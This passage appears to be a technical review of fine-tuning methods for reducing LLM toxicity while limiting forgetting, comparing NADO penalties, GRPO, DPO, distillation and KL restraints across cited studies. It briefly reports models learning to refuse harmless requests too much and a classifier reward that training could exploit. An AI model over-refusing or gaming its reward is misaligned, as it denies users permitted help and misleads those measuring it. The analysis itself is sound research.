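Training only on toxicity data can make a model forget what it learned earlier, so Meng and colleagues mixed in an equal share of Wikitext, which comes from Wikipedia. But they had trained NADO on continuations of ToxiGen prompts, which are machine-written statements about minority groups, so its estimates were unreliable for encyclopaedia articles.

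Their "adaptive" version gives each kind of text its own penalty:

- On toxicity data, the penalty is λ × KL(p ‖ q), which pulls the model towards passing outputs.
- On general text, the penalty is λ × KL(p ‖ p₀), where p₀ is the original model. This discourages any change.

The ordinary SFT loss applies to both. "Adaptive" is a loose description, because the developer assigns a penalty to each dataset in advance and keeps it fixed during training.

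The company could use the toxicity penalty on its support conversations and the preserving penalty on French text and code. The original model does not know the company's products, so a strong penalty for moving away from it would also slow down learning about them from the product manuals. The toxicity penalty, or no penalty at all, would make more sense for the manuals.

### What running in parallel saves

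In the sequential version, each stage starts after the previous one finishes. The parallel version runs all three stages at once on the results of the previous round. While the language model trains, another copy writes the next batch of replies and NADO trains on the previous batch. The language model's updates therefore rely on samples two rounds older than in the sequential version.

Meng and colleagues report that this makes training three times faster when the three stages take equal time, which is the largest speed-up possible. If the stages of the first round still have to run one after another, as in their diagram, five rounds take as long as 7 stages instead of 15, a speed-up of 2.1. The speed-up approaches three as the number of rounds grows.

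Parallel training does not reduce the total amount of computation. Llama-7B has 32 layers and the NADO used with it has eight of the same size, or about 1.9 billion parameters including the vocabulary matrices. With N as the number of parameters in the language model, the earlier cost estimates give these totals for each sampled token:

| Method | Sampling | Auxiliary model | Training the language model | Total |
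|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on existing text | none | none | 6N | 6N |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 2N | none | 6N | 8N |
| Penalty with NADO | 2N | 2.2N | 6N | 10.2N |

These totals assume the language model trains on every sampled reply. The penalty method then takes about 1.7 times as much computation as SFT on the same amount of text, and about 1.3 times as much as plain reinforcement learning. The preserving penalty adds at most 2N per token of general text, because the original model must also process that text.

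The paper's efficiency claim is therefore mainly about elapsed time, and it depends on having enough hardware to run three jobs at once. Training NADO would also need about 30 GB of memory on top of the 112 GB for the language model. Meng calls the extra time and space "negligible" in the dissertation, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates. The paper's appendix gives learning rates, layer counts and values of λ, but no hardware or training hours, so readers can't check the claim against the compute actually used.

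Getting labels from the oracle can also take a long time. In an earlier experiment in the dissertation, Meng used NADO to control OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, during generation. He sampled 200 sentences for each of 20,000 prompts and scored all four million with Perspective API. At 100 milliseconds per call, scoring them one after another would take 111 hours.

The auxiliary model can be much smaller than the one in the 2024 paper. For OPT-30B, a NADO with 350 million parameters reduced the average worst toxicity score among 25 outputs from 0.55 to 0.32 and raised perplexity from 9.27 to 11.65. A 125-million-parameter version controlled toxicity about as well. If this also holds for fine-tuning, most of the 2.2N for the auxiliary model is avoidable.

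### The detoxification experiment

In 2024, Meng and colleagues tested the method on Meta's Llama-7B. They used 50,000 training prompts and 5,000 test prompts from each of two datasets, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen. The model generated 32 tokens per prompt, and λ was 5.

| Method | Mean Perspective score, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic outputs, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.315 | 23.0% |
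| Reinforcement learning | 0.269 | 12.3% |
| NADO during generation | 0.289 | 14.4% |
| Penalty, sequential | 0.259 | 11.0% |
| Penalty, parallel | 0.261 | 10.9% |

The parallel version did as well as the sequential one, so using older samples did not visibly hurt the results. Both fine-tuned models were less toxic than the model that NADO guided during generation. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the repeated updates, which is consistent with the calculation above, where a moving reference did better than a fixed one.

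None of the methods came close to satisfying δ = 1. About 11% of the outputs on ToxiGen were still toxic after training. The shortfall on RealToxicityPrompts was larger, because the oracle used in training there rejected any output with a Perspective score above 0.1. The mean score was 0.261, so at least 18% of outputs must have scored above 0.1, even if all of those had the maximum score of 1.

The description of the comparison is also unclear. Meng and colleagues write that reinforcement learning and NADO sampled replies to the evaluation prompts, whereas the new method used the separate training set. This may just be loose wording, since they also write that all methods had the same amount of training data. If it is literally true, reinforcement learning and NADO trained on the test prompts, so the methods were not compared under the same conditions.

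### Toxicity and utility together

The next experiment trained Llama-7B and Falcon-7B, another 2023 model, on equal parts ToxiGen and Wikitext, with λ set to 10. It measured utility by MMLU and average accuracy on four commonsense tests. All figures are percentages.

| Llama-7B | Toxic outputs | MMLU | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.0 | 35.1 | 75.6 |
| Filtering | 21.9 | 34.6 | 75.1 |
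| Reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 33.6 | 73.2 |
| NADO during generation | 16.8 | 31.1 | 71.4 |
| Penalty, non-adaptive | 13.6 | 30.4 | 71.9 |
| Penalty, adaptive | 14.2 | 33.9 | 73.6 |

| Falcon-7B | Toxic outputs | MMLU | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.0 | 27.2 | 76.1 |
| Filtering | 13.6 | 26.4 | 74.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 9.8 | 25.4 | 74.4 |
| NADO during generation | 7.3 | 23.6 | 72.5 |
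| Penalty, non-adaptive | 7.1 | 24.1 | 71.8 |
| Penalty, adaptive | 7.3 | 26.1 | 74.5 |

The best-supported result is that the preserving penalty helps. On Llama, the adaptive version scored 3.5 points higher on MMLU and 1.7 points higher on commonsense than the non-adaptive one, with only 0.6 points more toxicity. On Falcon, the adaptive version scored 2.7 points higher on commonsense, with almost the same toxicity.

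Falcon's MMLU scores are of very little use for measuring lost utility, because the original model scored only 27.2%, and guessing on a four-choice test gives about 25%. Two of the controlled versions scored below chance.

The adaptive method did better than reinforcement learning on all three measures for both models, but most of the margins were small. On Llama, its toxicity rate was one point lower, with a standard error of about 0.7 points given 5,000 test outputs per method. The commonsense leads of 0.4 and 0.1 points and Llama's lead on MMLU were also within sampling error. Falcon's toxicity rate was 2.5 points lower, which is more than the choice of test prompts could explain. These calculations don't cover variation between training runs, and the tables have no error bars or repeated runs.

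Meng and colleagues also had OPT-30B compare pairs of outputs on ToxiGen prompts. It chose the adaptive model's output over the original model's in 51.4% of comparisons, over the filtered model's in 61.6% and over the reinforcement-learning model's in 61.3%. This is weak evidence that writing quality survived, because OPT-30B is a 2022 model without instruction tuning and the researchers did not check its choices against human ratings. The prompts also all came from ToxiGen, so the comparison would not detect damage to the company's code or French.

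### Recognising abuse without producing it

The company may also want its model to flag abusive messages. Training on labelled abuse could teach it to write abuse as well as recognise it. Meng and colleagues tested this on a Jigsaw dataset of comments with toxicity labels. They turned each comment and its label into a sentence, then fine-tuned Llama-7B with and without the penalty.

They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the model gives a random toxic comment a higher toxicity score than a random harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

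| Training | Mean Perspective score of outputs | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.315 | 0.910 |
| SFT on comments and labels | 0.344 | 0.966 |
| SFT on comments and labels, with penalty | 0.288 | 0.959 |
| SFT on labels only | 0.314 | 0.972 |

With the penalty, detection of toxic text improved almost as much as with ordinary SFT, while the outputs became less toxic.

Computing the loss only on the labels is a simpler way to avoid the conflict, as the last row shows. The model was not trained to write the toxic comments. Its outputs were no more toxic than before, and its detection was the best in the table. If the company only wants to train a detector without making its model more toxic, it can leave the comments out of the loss and skip the auxiliary model. The penalty is useful if the company also wants to reduce toxicity.

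### Is it the best trade-off?

Meng and colleagues claim the best current trade-off between toxicity and utility among the methods they tested. Their figures for the adaptive method narrowly support this claim, but do not show that its way of controlling toxicity is better than reinforcement learning.

The reinforcement-learning baseline was plain policy gradient. Its description includes no KL penalty for diverging from the original model, although such penalties were already standard. Without its utility-preserving penalty, the new method had lower utility than this baseline. On Llama, the non-adaptive version scored 3.2 points lower on MMLU and 1.3 points lower on commonsense, but its toxicity was also 1.6 points lower. Reinforcement learning with the same utility-preserving penalty on Wikitext might have matched or beaten the adaptive method.

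Meng and colleagues also dismiss preference optimisation, arguing that a direct toxicity score is a much more effective reward than pairs of better and worse outputs. This is plausible when a good classifier is available, but they report no experiment to support it.

The toxicity figures also have the weakness described earlier, because the same classifier supplied the training labels and graded the results. The experiments covered only one attribute, two 7-billion-parameter models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and replies of 32 tokens. They provide little evidence of how well the method would keep a modern chat model polite through a long argument.

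Meng and colleagues warn that a model trained on abusive text may learn toxic phrases it could not have produced before, even if it becomes less toxic overall. Anyone could also use the method to make a model more toxic by reversing the oracle's labels.

### Later work

Researchers have cited the 2024 method, but as of late 2026 no independent replication seems to have appeared. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) mentions it among methods that change a model's weights, but leaves it out of a table comparing 13 earlier approaches. *UniDetox*, which also trains models to be less toxic, compares its results with other methods but not with this one. Old toxicity scores can't replace a direct comparison because Perspective's scores change over time, which is why Saglam and Kalogerias reran all their baselines.

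NADO has had more follow-up. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) groups it with methods that steer generation with a trained classifier and cannot guarantee that an output meets the constraint. A model trained to imitate NADO's reference also lacks this guarantee, so a company that needs it would still have to check each reply before sending it.

In one version of DiNADO, Lu and colleagues removed the need for a separate auxiliary network. They train a LoRA correction to the language model and use the ratio between the model's new and original token probabilities in place of NADO's estimates. The finished model has no extra parameters to run. Their experiments covered formal translation and writing sentences with required words, so the method remains untested for toxicity.

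## Training on the model's own outputs

Meng and colleagues' penalty method trains a second network on replies sampled from the model, then uses that network to guide the model. The company could drop the second network and train the model directly on the oracle's verdicts, which is the simplest form of reinforcement learning. This takes a lot of sampling, but in many experiments it has caused much less forgetting than SFT.

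### The policy-gradient loop

Each round of training has four steps. The current model writes replies to a batch of prompts, and the oracle scores them. The trainer converts each score into a weight called the advantage, and an update then makes replies with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. The loss is

loss = −E[ A(x, y) × ln p(y | x) ]

where the replies y come from the model p itself and A is the advantage. If A is 1 for every reply that passes and 0 for every reply that fails, this is SFT on the model's own passing replies, with fresh replies after every update.

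Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, calculates each reply's advantage by comparing it with other replies to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from the reply's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the company's model writes ten replies to a furious customer, and the nine polite ones each receive a reward of 1 while the abusive one receives 0. The average reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so each polite reply has an advantage of 0.33 and the abusive one has −3.

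If all ten replies pass, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. GRPO, like NADO, therefore has fewer failures to train on as the model improves. At an abuse rate of 0.2%, 98% of groups contain no abusive reply and so have no effect on training.

Many versions also subtract β × KL(p ‖ p₀) from the reward, where p₀ is the base model. With a reward of 0 or 1, the best distribution under this penalty multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β), as shown earlier. For a typical β of 0.05, this factor is about 485 million, so the penalty hardly limits control and mostly discourages changes that earn no reward.

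### Preference optimisation without sampling

In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a separate model that developers train on pairs of better and worse replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Its loss for a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋ is

loss = −ln σ( β ln( p(y₊)/p₀(y₊) ) − β ln( p(y₋)/p₀(y₋) ) )

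where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability.

The formula follows from exponential tilting. The best model for a reward r gives each reply a probability of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, so r(y) equals β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) plus a constant. The constant is the same for both replies, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards, r₁ − r₂. If people prefer the first reply with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), the loss is lowest when the model's implied rewards give this probability.

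If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of a polite reply and halves that of an abusive one, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. It would fall by the same amount if the polite reply became half as likely and the abusive one an eighth as likely. In that case, the lost probability would go to replies that nobody compared.

DPO generates no text during training. It needs a pair of replies for each prompt and the base model's probabilities for both, which the trainer can compute once and store.

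### A teacher that scores every token

An oracle gives one verdict for a whole reply. If a 200-token reply contains correct instructions and one insult, the policy-gradient update makes both the instructions and the insult less likely. *EOPSA* (2026), a paper on safety training, argues that spreading one reward over every token can increase the safety tax.

On-policy distillation gives feedback on each token. The model being trained, called the student, writes a reply. At each position, a teacher model computes its own probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far, and the loss is the divergence between the two distributions:

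loss = E[ D( teacher(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ student(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ]

The average is over the student's own partial replies. In ordinary distillation, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, so it isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes.

The teacher can be a larger model or, in self-distillation, the same model with extra instructions. The company could tell a copy of its model to stay courteous whatever the customer says, then train the model to reply that way without the instruction. The reference distribution in Meng and colleagues' method has much the same role as a teacher, though they had to train a network to compute it.

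### What each method costs

By the earlier estimate, training on k sampled outputs per prompt costs (2 + 6)k/6 times as much as SFT on one written output. The table extends that estimate to the other methods, assuming replies of equal length and a teacher of the same size as the student:

| Method | New samples per prompt | Supervision per prompt | Extra model | Compute relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
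| SFT | 0 | one written reply | none | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | 1 | teacher's probabilities | teacher | 1.7 |
| DPO | 0 | one pair of replies | base model | 2.7 |
| GRPO | 10 | ten verdicts | none, or a reward model | 13.3 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 10 | ten verdicts | base model, and perhaps a reward model | 16.7 |

These figures cover one pass over the prompts and exclude the compute used to run a reward model. On-policy distillation appears to need little compute because one sample per prompt can be enough when every token gets its own feedback. A teacher ten times larger than the student would raise the method's compute from 1.7 to 4.7.

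### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets under SFT and under GRPO. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. GRPO sampled 64 answers per prompt, rewarded only correctness and had no KL penalty. SFT used the same prompts with correct answers. The mathematics answers came from DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, and the chemistry answers came from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

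Six benchmarks measured retention of common sense, truthfulness, knowledge, instruction following and code. The comparison used Pareto frontiers from dozens of models trained with different settings, so the results do not depend on a single learning rate.

As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the six benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT. They fell most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain in accuracy came with a large loss on the benchmarks. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same difference when tested on opening and closing drawers.

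SFT on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Bethune and colleagues found that forgetting decreases with model size, but they measured loss on pretraining text, which can stay low while benchmark scores fall.

### Does distance from the base model explain forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning shifts the model's outputs on the new task, measured by KL(base ‖ tuned). They tested this on a network small enough to train hundreds of times. The new task was to name any digit with the same parity as a handwritten digit, and the old task was to classify pictures of clothing.

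Many output distributions are fully correct in this task, and some are much further from the base model's than others. Suppose that, for an even digit, the base network gives each of the five even labels 18% and the odd labels 10% in total. The closest fully correct distribution gives each even label 20%, a KL(new ‖ base) of 0.105 nats. If the SFT label is always "0", the network also learns to answer correctly, but the target is 1.71 nats away.

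Across training methods, a quadratic function of KL(base ‖ tuned) predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96. The R² was 0.93 for KL(tuned ‖ base) and 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how much the weights had changed. For the language models, the R² for KL(base ‖ tuned) was 0.71.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used the toy task to test the idea directly. They calculated the correct distribution closest to the base network and ran SFT on labels drawn from it, which caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's results. At least in this setting, the target distribution mattered more than the training algorithm.

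On the chemistry questions, they also separated two features of GRPO: its use of fresh samples and its use of wrong answers as negative examples. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO did. SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from fixed pairs, caused forgetting similar to that from SFT. The benefit therefore seems to come from fresh sampling rather than negative examples. DPO might do somewhat better than SimPO because it uses a reference model.

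They prove that, with a reward of 0 or 1, policy gradient converges to the distribution with the lowest KL(tuned ‖ base) among the fully correct distributions the model can represent. The proof treats each round as two steps. The first discards the failing outputs and scales up the probabilities of the rest, and the second fits the model to the result. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the model's family of distributions has a geometric property that neural networks generally lack, and that the fit is nearly exact in every round.

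A single gradient update only approximates an exact fit. Suppose two acceptable replies have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and an abusive reply has the remaining 0.2. In a model with one adjustable score per reply, the update raises the two acceptable scores in proportion to 0.12 and 0.04. This increases the ratio between the probabilities of the acceptable replies, whereas the closest compliant distribution would keep it at three to one.

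*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which training without a KL penalty eventually collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most likely at the start. This fits the repetitive text Khalifa and colleagues got when they rewarded GPT-2 only for meeting a constraint. Reinforcement learning may stay close to the base model in a short run on a varied task, but this is not guaranteed.

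### Where the distance fails

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Chen and colleagues who tested replay, ran a similar comparison in *Retaining by Doing* on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, exam questions or arithmetic puzzles, then tested it on the other tasks, harder mathematics and two safety datasets. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points, with negative drops meaning improvement.

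| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, exam questions | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, exam questions | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

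GRPO caused less forgetting than SFT in every row, but it improved instruction following less. SFT on arithmetic also made the Llama model worse at conversation. On a chat benchmark, the model's answers beat GPT-4's in 41.6% of comparisons before training, 0.0% after SFT and 42.0% after GRPO. The fall to zero probably means that the model had started to answer everything in the style of an arithmetic puzzle.

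Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when the Llama models were trained on instruction following. SFT on correct answers that the model wrote before training still caused a lot of forgetting, but SFT on answers resampled at the start of each epoch caused little or none.

They explain the pattern with a version of the two-mode model described earlier, in which reinforcement learning shifts the new mode without taking probability from the old one. In the same simulation, reinforcement learning starts to damage the old mode when the new task is far from anything the model already does.

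Their data only partly support KL as the explanation. GRPO had the smallest KL and the smallest drop on each task. Across all models, methods and tasks, however, the correlation between KL(base ‖ tuned) and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. For the smallest Llama model, SFT on instructions gave a KL of 61 and a drop of 26.2 points, while GRPO on arithmetic gave a KL of 71 and no drop.

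The 0.52 is not directly comparable with the R² of 0.71, which came from a curve instead of a straight line. Chen and colleagues also pooled tasks with very different typical KL values, and estimated each value from 100 examples. But even within one task, the SFT variant with the larger KL sometimes caused less forgetting.

Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, reports a sharper mismatch. He trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics and measured retention as the share of its original scores that it kept on TruthfulQA and MMLU:

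| Training | Mathematics | Retention | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 1.00 | 0.0096 |
| Aggressive SFT | 42.0% | 0.83 | 0.0109 |
| On-policy distillation from the aggressive SFT model | 46.6% | 0.95 | 0.0109 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.2% | 0.99 | 0.0110 |

The last three models drifted almost equally far, yet their retention ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. The KL explanation could still hold, because Nie measured drift by comparing the words in the models' outputs, and two models can use similar words with very different probabilities. But the results show that a convenient measure of drift like this one can miss most of the loss in retention.

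The distilled student beat its teacher on all three tests, which Nie attributes to training on the student's own partial answers. On TruthfulQA and MMLU, however, the student scored between the original model and the teacher, so it may simply have copied only part of the teacher's decline in performance. Distillation was also fragile. Accuracy on mathematics fell to 4.0% when the teacher supplied only next-token probabilities, but recovered when the teacher wrote short continuations of the student's text.

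Mild SFT had the best mathematics score in the table, with no losses. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that a lower learning rate reduced both forgetting and the accuracy SFT reached. Whether mild SFT is enough probably depends on how far the new task is from what the model can already do.

### What survives

Training on fresh samples reduced forgetting in all three studies, but no single distance measure reliably predicted forgetting. Developers can therefore judge the risk of forgetting more safely from the source of the training text than from the KL measured during training. A very large KL is still a reason to rerun the benchmarks.

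Training on a model's own samples does not fully protect its other abilities either. Cheng and colleagues used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. SFT damaged Gemma on every kind of task outside mathematics, yet the SFT version of Qwen beat the versions trained by reinforcement learning on a set of hard science questions.

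Reinforcement learning also reduced the variety of the Qwen model's solutions, which single-answer accuracy does not measure. Over 16 attempts at each question, the model used 3.24 different solution strategies on average before reinforcement learning and 2.66 afterwards. A support model trained to be polite in this way might also start giving everyone the same few replies.

The company therefore has to sample from the model to preserve utility, which raises the cost of training. With 64 samples per prompt, as in *RL's Razor*, one pass costs about 85 times as much as SFT on one written answer. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 512 prompts at each of 200 steps, or 1.6 million answers, each up to 16,384 tokens long. The company would spend much less, because support replies are far shorter and politeness is easier to learn than mathematics, but the cost relative to SFT would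 not fall unless it used fewer samples per prompt.

Reinforcement learning also cannot reward a reply that the model never produces. The company's model already answers most furious customers politely, so training can reinforce those replies. But it will not produce the reset procedure for a new product, however many replies it samples. It therefore makes sense to use SFT for the manuals and train on sampled replies for politeness.

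### Cheaper ways to get similar data

Resampling once per epoch, as Chen and colleagues did, is the simplest way to make this training more efficient. It mainly saves time and engineering effort, because the software can generate all the replies in one large batch instead of switching between generation and training at every step. It saves less computation, because generating a token takes only a third as many operations as training on it, and the model still generates the same number of replies if every epoch uses new ones.

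*Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) keeps ordinary SFT but changes the expert answers until they resemble the model's own writing. The base model is given an expert solution and starts to write an equivalent one in its own words. The algorithm then repeatedly picks a random point in the draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours text the model would be likely to write without the expert solution. In theory, this converges to the base model's distribution restricted to equivalent answers, which is again the closest compliant distribution.

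They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with five benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics to measure retention. All figures are percentages:

| Training | Chemistry | Retention tests | Medicine | Retention tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 59.7 | 35.3 | 59.7 |
| SFT on expert answers | 61.8 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 35.3 |
| SFT on a single rewrite | 61.3 | 55.8 | 45.7 | 51.2 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 61.8 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 50.1 |
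| SFT on resampled answers | 66.0 | 58.6 | 45.8 | 51.6 |

Resampling had the best average retention on both tasks. In medicine, though, a single rewrite did almost as well, and resampling reduced knowledge despite the high average. MMLU fell from 68.7% to 52.3% with resampled answers and to 61.4% after plain SFT. Resampling's 4.2-point lead over self-distillation on the chemistry test is suggestive but not conclusive, because the test had only 600 questions.

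Resampling does not clearly require less computation than reinforcement learning. Karan and colleagues estimate the number of generated tokens per example as M × T²/(4B), where M is the number of rewriting steps, T is the length of the answer and B is the size of the blocks in which the algorithm extends it. They used 10 steps and a maximum length of 1,856 tokens. They describe their setting of 32 as the number of blocks, although B in the formula is the block size. An answer of maximum length requires about 148,000 generated tokens if 32 is the number of blocks, or 269,000 if it is the block size. These figures correspond to 27 and 48 times the computation of one SFT pass, compared with 21 times for one pass of GRPO with 16 samples.

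Developers need to run resampling only once and can reuse the text for every epoch and trial run. The computation grows with the square of the text's length, so a 300-token support reply with blocks of 32 tokens would take only about eight times as much as one SFT pass. But the text suits only the model that helped to generate it. Qwen did worse than every baseline when trained on text resampled for another model. For a company with a small budget, the single rewrite is a better first choice, since it takes less computation than an SFT pass and recovered much of the lost retention.

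*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes group fine-tuning, which mixes sampled and written answers in groups of eight. Each group has one expert answer, three from a 72-billion-parameter teacher and four from the model itself. The method scores them all and computes advantages as GRPO does. It also shrinks the updates for tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, because SFT on unfamiliar text can otherwise produce very large updates.

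After training on mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost an average of 5.9 points on three other tests with SFT and 0.4 with GRPO, and gained 0.3 with GFT. Two of the three tests were arithmetic word problems, which are too similar to the training data to measure forgetting well. Mixing written answers with sampled ones did improve learning. A smaller Qwen model averaged 45.6% on three mathematics tests after training on groups of two written and six sampled answers, compared with 30.8% after training on groups of sampled answers alone.

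Gan and colleagues say that preparing the groups takes far less extra computation than online reinforcement learning. By the operation counts used here, halving the number of samples while still training on eight answers saves only an eighth of the computation. If the teacher's answers don't already exist, generating three of them with a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 2.6 times as much computation as all the rest of the work on a 3-billion-parameter student. The method saves computation mainly for developers who already have such answers.

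### From tasks to attributes

Most of these experiments taught a model to solve problems with checkable answers, so their results may not carry over to politeness or toxicity. One reason to think they would is that a model that already passes the oracle nine times out of ten needs only a small change, and sampling yields plenty of good replies close to its own style. However, a toxicity classifier is easier to exploit than an answer key, and training on the model's own samples would reinforce any replies that the classifier wrongly accepts.

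A few experiments test attributes directly. In the cleanest, *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained models to give shorter answers. SFT on answers continually resampled from the model cut length quickly and kept accuracy, while SFT on fixed data shortened answers only modestly and lost substantial accuracy. Length is an unusually easy attribute because software can measure it exactly.

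The evidence on refusal is mixed. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports better reasoning and safety scores averaging 4.0 points higher than those of ThinkSafe, an off-policy method. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), the teacher is a copy of the model with a written safety policy in its prompt. Training reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of compliance with harmless requests that looked dangerous from 94.4% to 88.8%. The rate fell further with SFT, to 81.6%, and with AlphaAlign, a reinforcement-learning method, to 84.0%.

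In AlphaAlign, the model learned to refuse too much even though it was trained on its own samples. Unnecessary refusals come from a fault in what the training rewards, and fresh samples do not correct that fault.

For toxicity, the closest test is the reinforcement-learning baseline of Meng and colleagues, which reduced toxicity much more than SFT on filtered data but also lost more utility. The company needs to know which method would preserve more utility if both reduced toxicity equally, and this test doesn't show that.

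## Restraining the update and averaging the weights

Sampling fresh replies protects old abilities by changing the training text. If the company would rather keep its manuals and support conversations as they are, it can run ordinary SFT on them and limit the loss of old abilities during training, either by penalising changes in the model's outputs or by altering each gradient. It can also recover part of what was lost after training by averaging the tuned weights with the original ones.

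### A penalty for leaving the base model

The simplest restraint adds a KL divergence from the base model p₀ to the SFT loss. For a training token y, the loss is

loss = −ln p(y) + λ × KL(p₀ ‖ p)

Apart from a constant, this equals (1 + λ) × KL(r ‖ p), where r is a mixture that puts a share α = 1/(1 + λ) of the probability on y and spreads the rest as the base model would. So the penalty softens the target. If the base model gives y a probability of 0.30, the target probability for y is 1 in plain SFT, 0.94 with λ = 0.1, and 0.53 with λ = 2. Running the base model as well adds about a third to the computation.

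Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, tested such penalties on models that fix software bugs. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who added 4chan text to pretraining data.) They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,000 recorded agent sessions, then tested it on 89 bug-fixing tasks from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Three other tests covered science questions, use of software tools and programming. They measured drift as the average KL(base ‖ tuned) per token on 120 sessions left out of training.

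| Training | Bugs fixed (of 89) | Science (of 198) | Tools (of 200) | Programming (of 120) | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 151 | 111 | 60 | 0 |
| SFT | 59 | 133 | 100 | 48 | 0.0732 |
| SFT with KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 57 | 130 | 105 | 44 | 0.0431 |
| PSFT | 53 | 142 | 112 | 63 | 0.0026 |
| PG-SFT | 59 | 150 | 111 | 61 | 0.0080 |
| Uniform target, α = 0.35 | 50 | 140 | 114 | 72 | 0.0057 |

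The penalty cut drift by 41%, but the model did no better on the three other tests than after plain SFT. Li and colleagues conclude that a fixed KL penalty does not reliably preserve abilities.

That conclusion is too broad, because a λ of 0.1 leaves 91% of the target on the training token. The last row of the table is also a fixed KL penalty, equivalent to a λ of about 1.9. The model trained with it averaged 62.6% on the three other tests, compared with 60.6% for the base model and 52.4% after SFT. The strong penalty preserved the old abilities, but the model fixed fewer bugs than it did before training.

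### Limiting each step, or choosing where to push

Proximal SFT (PSFT), an earlier method, compares the probability of each training token with its probability under a recent copy of the model rather than a fixed anchor. It clips the objective so that training does not reward an increase beyond 28%. Of the four main methods, PSFT stayed closest to the base model and learned the target worst. A second model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, fixed 18 bugs before fine-tuning, 12 after PSFT and 31 after SFT. Clipping may not be the cause of these results, though, because PSFT also used a learning rate 50 times lower than the other methods and ran for three times as many steps as they took on the first model.

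Privilege-guided SFT (PG-SFT), the new method, uses the same softened target as a KL penalty but chooses α separately for each turn of the agent's session. A turn contains some reasoning and the action that follows from it. The trainer shows the frozen base model a hint about that action and measures how much more probable the turn's tokens become. If b is a token's probability without the hint and s its probability with it, then

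α = Σ max(s − b, 0) / Σ (1 − b)

Suppose a turn has two tokens, and the hint raises the probability of the first from 0.4 to 0.7 and of the second from 0.7 to 0.8. The gains add up to 0.4 and the maximum possible gains to 0.9, so α is 0.44 and the targets for the two tokens are 0.67 and 0.83. The update is stronger for a turn that follows naturally from its action than for one full of odd phrasing that the hint does not explain, so less of the change in the model goes toward copying somebody's style.

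PG-SFT fixed as many bugs as SFT and scored within one question of the base model on each of the other tests. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it fixed 27 bugs, four fewer than SFT, but answered 110 tool-use questions correctly, compared with 102 before fine-tuning and 48 after SFT.

Li and colleagues included a row with a uniform α of 0.35, PG-SFT's average, to test whether the choice of turns matters. PG-SFT fixed nine more bugs and answered ten more science questions than the uniform version, but solved 11 fewer programming problems. With 89 tasks, one score has a standard error of about 4.5 tasks, and each version was trained only once. The result is encouraging, but a second run could easily fail to reproduce it.

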